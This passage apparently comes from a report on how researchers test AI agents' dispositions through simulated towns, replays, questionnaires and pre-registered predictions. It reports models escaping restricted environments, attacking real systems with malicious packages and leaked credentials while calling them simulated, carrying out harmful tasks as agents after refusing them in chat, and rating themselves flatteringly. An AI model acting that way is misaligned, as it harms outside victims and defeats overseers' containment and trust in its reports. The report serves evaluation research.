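Researchers can also question a saved agent without disturbing its town. Alisch and colleagues copied all fifty of their agents at eleven checkpoints and tested the copies outside the world, so no agent in the running society remembered the tests. They also restarted a world after swapping two agents' memories and conversations, and an agent given another's past behaved like the other agent from its next turn. All twenty transplant pairs used the same authoritarian donor, so other personalities might transfer less strongly. But if a few days of memories can change an agent this much, researchers should sample decisions from several worlds, not only the most eventful one.

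### Can a questionnaire replace the test?

Replay shows what a model does in situations that one town happened to produce. A claim about the model's disposition should also predict what it does elsewhere. Asking the model would be the easiest way to get such a prediction, and many researchers have tried it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued in March 2026 that this assumes that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. They doubt the first assumption because an agent reads messier input than a questionnaire, builds its actions out of many small steps, gets feedback as it goes, and plans using memory. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out when acting as agents. They also point out that if a model gives different answers to two wordings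 of the same scenario, at least one answer must be a wrong prediction. They call their evidence preliminary.

Other studies mostly support them. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models had to choose the description that best fitted their usual behaviour on 23 aspects of everyday tasks. Their choices matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour in concrete scenarios. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits even went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

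In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a likely reason. They asked 12 models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the answers with measured rates across nine sets of tests. The average correlation was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but their estimates for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own measured rates about as well, at 0.28. The models seem to describe AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent.

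### How situations change expressed values

The September 2026 study *Do LLMs Have Values?* sent each of 106 models 150,000 survey-style queries across 625 scenarios. A model's answers varied from one query to the next and shifted with the prompt and the model's reasoning, but they stayed around a centre that was hard to move. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of the most uniform national population in a worldwide survey. A single answer is therefore a poor measure of a model's expressed values, but a large sample across many prompts can locate the centre.

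Part of the evidence for the swing comes from a task of guessing which emoji belongs to a tweet, which has little to do with values. The rest of the study measures answers to questions, so the centre it finds may not describe how a model acts.

Studies of conduct suggest that some tendencies carry over from one task to another. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of single agents at work, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. They statistically removed the effects of task and scaffold, then kept only features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Of 318 features, 79 passed, and they formed six traits, such as being planful or talkative. The traits' average correlation with the models' self-reported personality scores, ignoring sign, was only 0.11. The six traits are good evidence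 that models have lasting styles of work, but weaker evidence about violence or theft. The test for consistency was also lenient, requiring an average correlation between tasks of only 0.3.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that certain models that were more cautious than others in navigation were also more cautious in medical triage and finance. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong and Evans (2026) described a behaviour mathematically in some versions of an economic problem, then used the description to predict choices in another version with the same payoffs but a different presentation. Across seven problems, the predictions lost substantial accuracy. The two results are compatible because one model can stay more cautious than another even if the exact probabilities of both models' choices change.

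### A prediction fixed in advance

A disposition claim passes a serious test if the researcher writes down a prediction for a new environment before seeing the results, and the prediction is more accurate than a forecast that uses no information about the model. The new environment should have different rules, tools and characters, but it must contain the kind of situation the claim is about. If replay suggests that model A retaliates, the researcher could predict how often its agents in a simulated office will take money back from a colleague who took theirs.

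The forecast that ignores the model can be the average behaviour of other models in the new environment. In this invented example, the figures are thefts per 100 opportunities by agents on model A:

| New environment | Prediction from replay | Average of other models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Market | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Ship's crew | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Predictions from replay are off by 5 in total and predictions from the other models' average are off by 7, so knowing about model A reduces the error by a modest 29% (1 − 5/7). Three environments are few, but with five, random guesses about whether model A would be above or below the other models' average would all be right only about 3% of the time.

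Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims in advance and scored them once on data they had set aside. The average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, better than any method that queried the model itself. Running the model through newly written scenarios of the same kind, which is close to what a simulated town does, reached only 0.14. In scenarios where agents could blackmail people or leak secrets, however, the new scenarios reached 0.56 and the average of other models 0.30, so a simulation may predict some kinds of misconduct well. The gap between the two methods also depends on how much models differ. If they all tend to misbehave in the same situations, there is little about any one model left to predict.

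A model's behavior in one town can be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the agents in the Emergence World town that had no crimes. In Anthropic's simulated tests, however, it committed a severely harmful act in 27% of runs of the hacking exercise. It also tried to get out of its restricted computing environment in 70% of runs of a set of coding tasks, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. These tests were much harsher than the town because the tasks had no solution within the rules. The results refute the claim that Sonnet 4.6 respects rules in general, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that it keeps the law in a town where it can prosper legally.

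### Pretend worlds and real ones

The victims in a simulated town are fictional, so whether a model's conduct there predicts its conduct in reality depends partly on whether it would act differently if it believed the harm was real.

Anthropic's incidents are unusually direct evidence because they involved models that were supposed to be in a simulation but weren't. Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a real security company's database. While doing this, it mostly described its surroundings as simulated.

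Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents. At the time, the company attributed them mainly to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

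There is a good case that a model's belief that it is in an exercise excuses little. Beliefs about what is real are a poor safeguard if they can survive strong contrary evidence or make no difference to what the model does. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its commands one at a time, they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. The investigators then replayed the moment before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, apparently because it assumed it had permission.

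But other replays show that a model's beliefs can change its actions. When a line in the output stated clearly that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The research model backed off in every rerun when investigators inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, and in none when they inserted a statement that it was not. For Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made little difference, but a notice prohibiting access cut the share of reruns in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%.

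A fire in a simulated town can be much weaker evidence that a model is careless if the model thinks the town is fictional. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless model burns a building in 60% of openly fictional scenes and a careful model does so in 50%, because both are willing to play a villain. The likelihood ratio in favour of carelessness is then only 1.2. If both models believed the building was real, and the rates were 30% and 1%, the ratio would be 30.

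Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise has the same weakness. In every run where the model did something severely harmful, it also said that something about the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, so the misconduct rates are probably too high. Mythos 5 behaved worst in the simulation, as it had in reality, but Anthropic built the simulation after the real incidents, so the result did not predict them. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

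Researchers who run a simulated town can measure how much the fictional setting affects a model's behavior by replaying the same decisions with different information about the victims. They could tell the model that the town is fictional in one version, leave this open in another, and give strong evidence in a third that a real person would lose money, with software blocking the action before it takes effect. If the model steals equally often in all three, the town's theft rate is useful evidence of how it would act when real people could be harmed. If theft disappears in the third version, the original rate mostly measures how the model plays a character.
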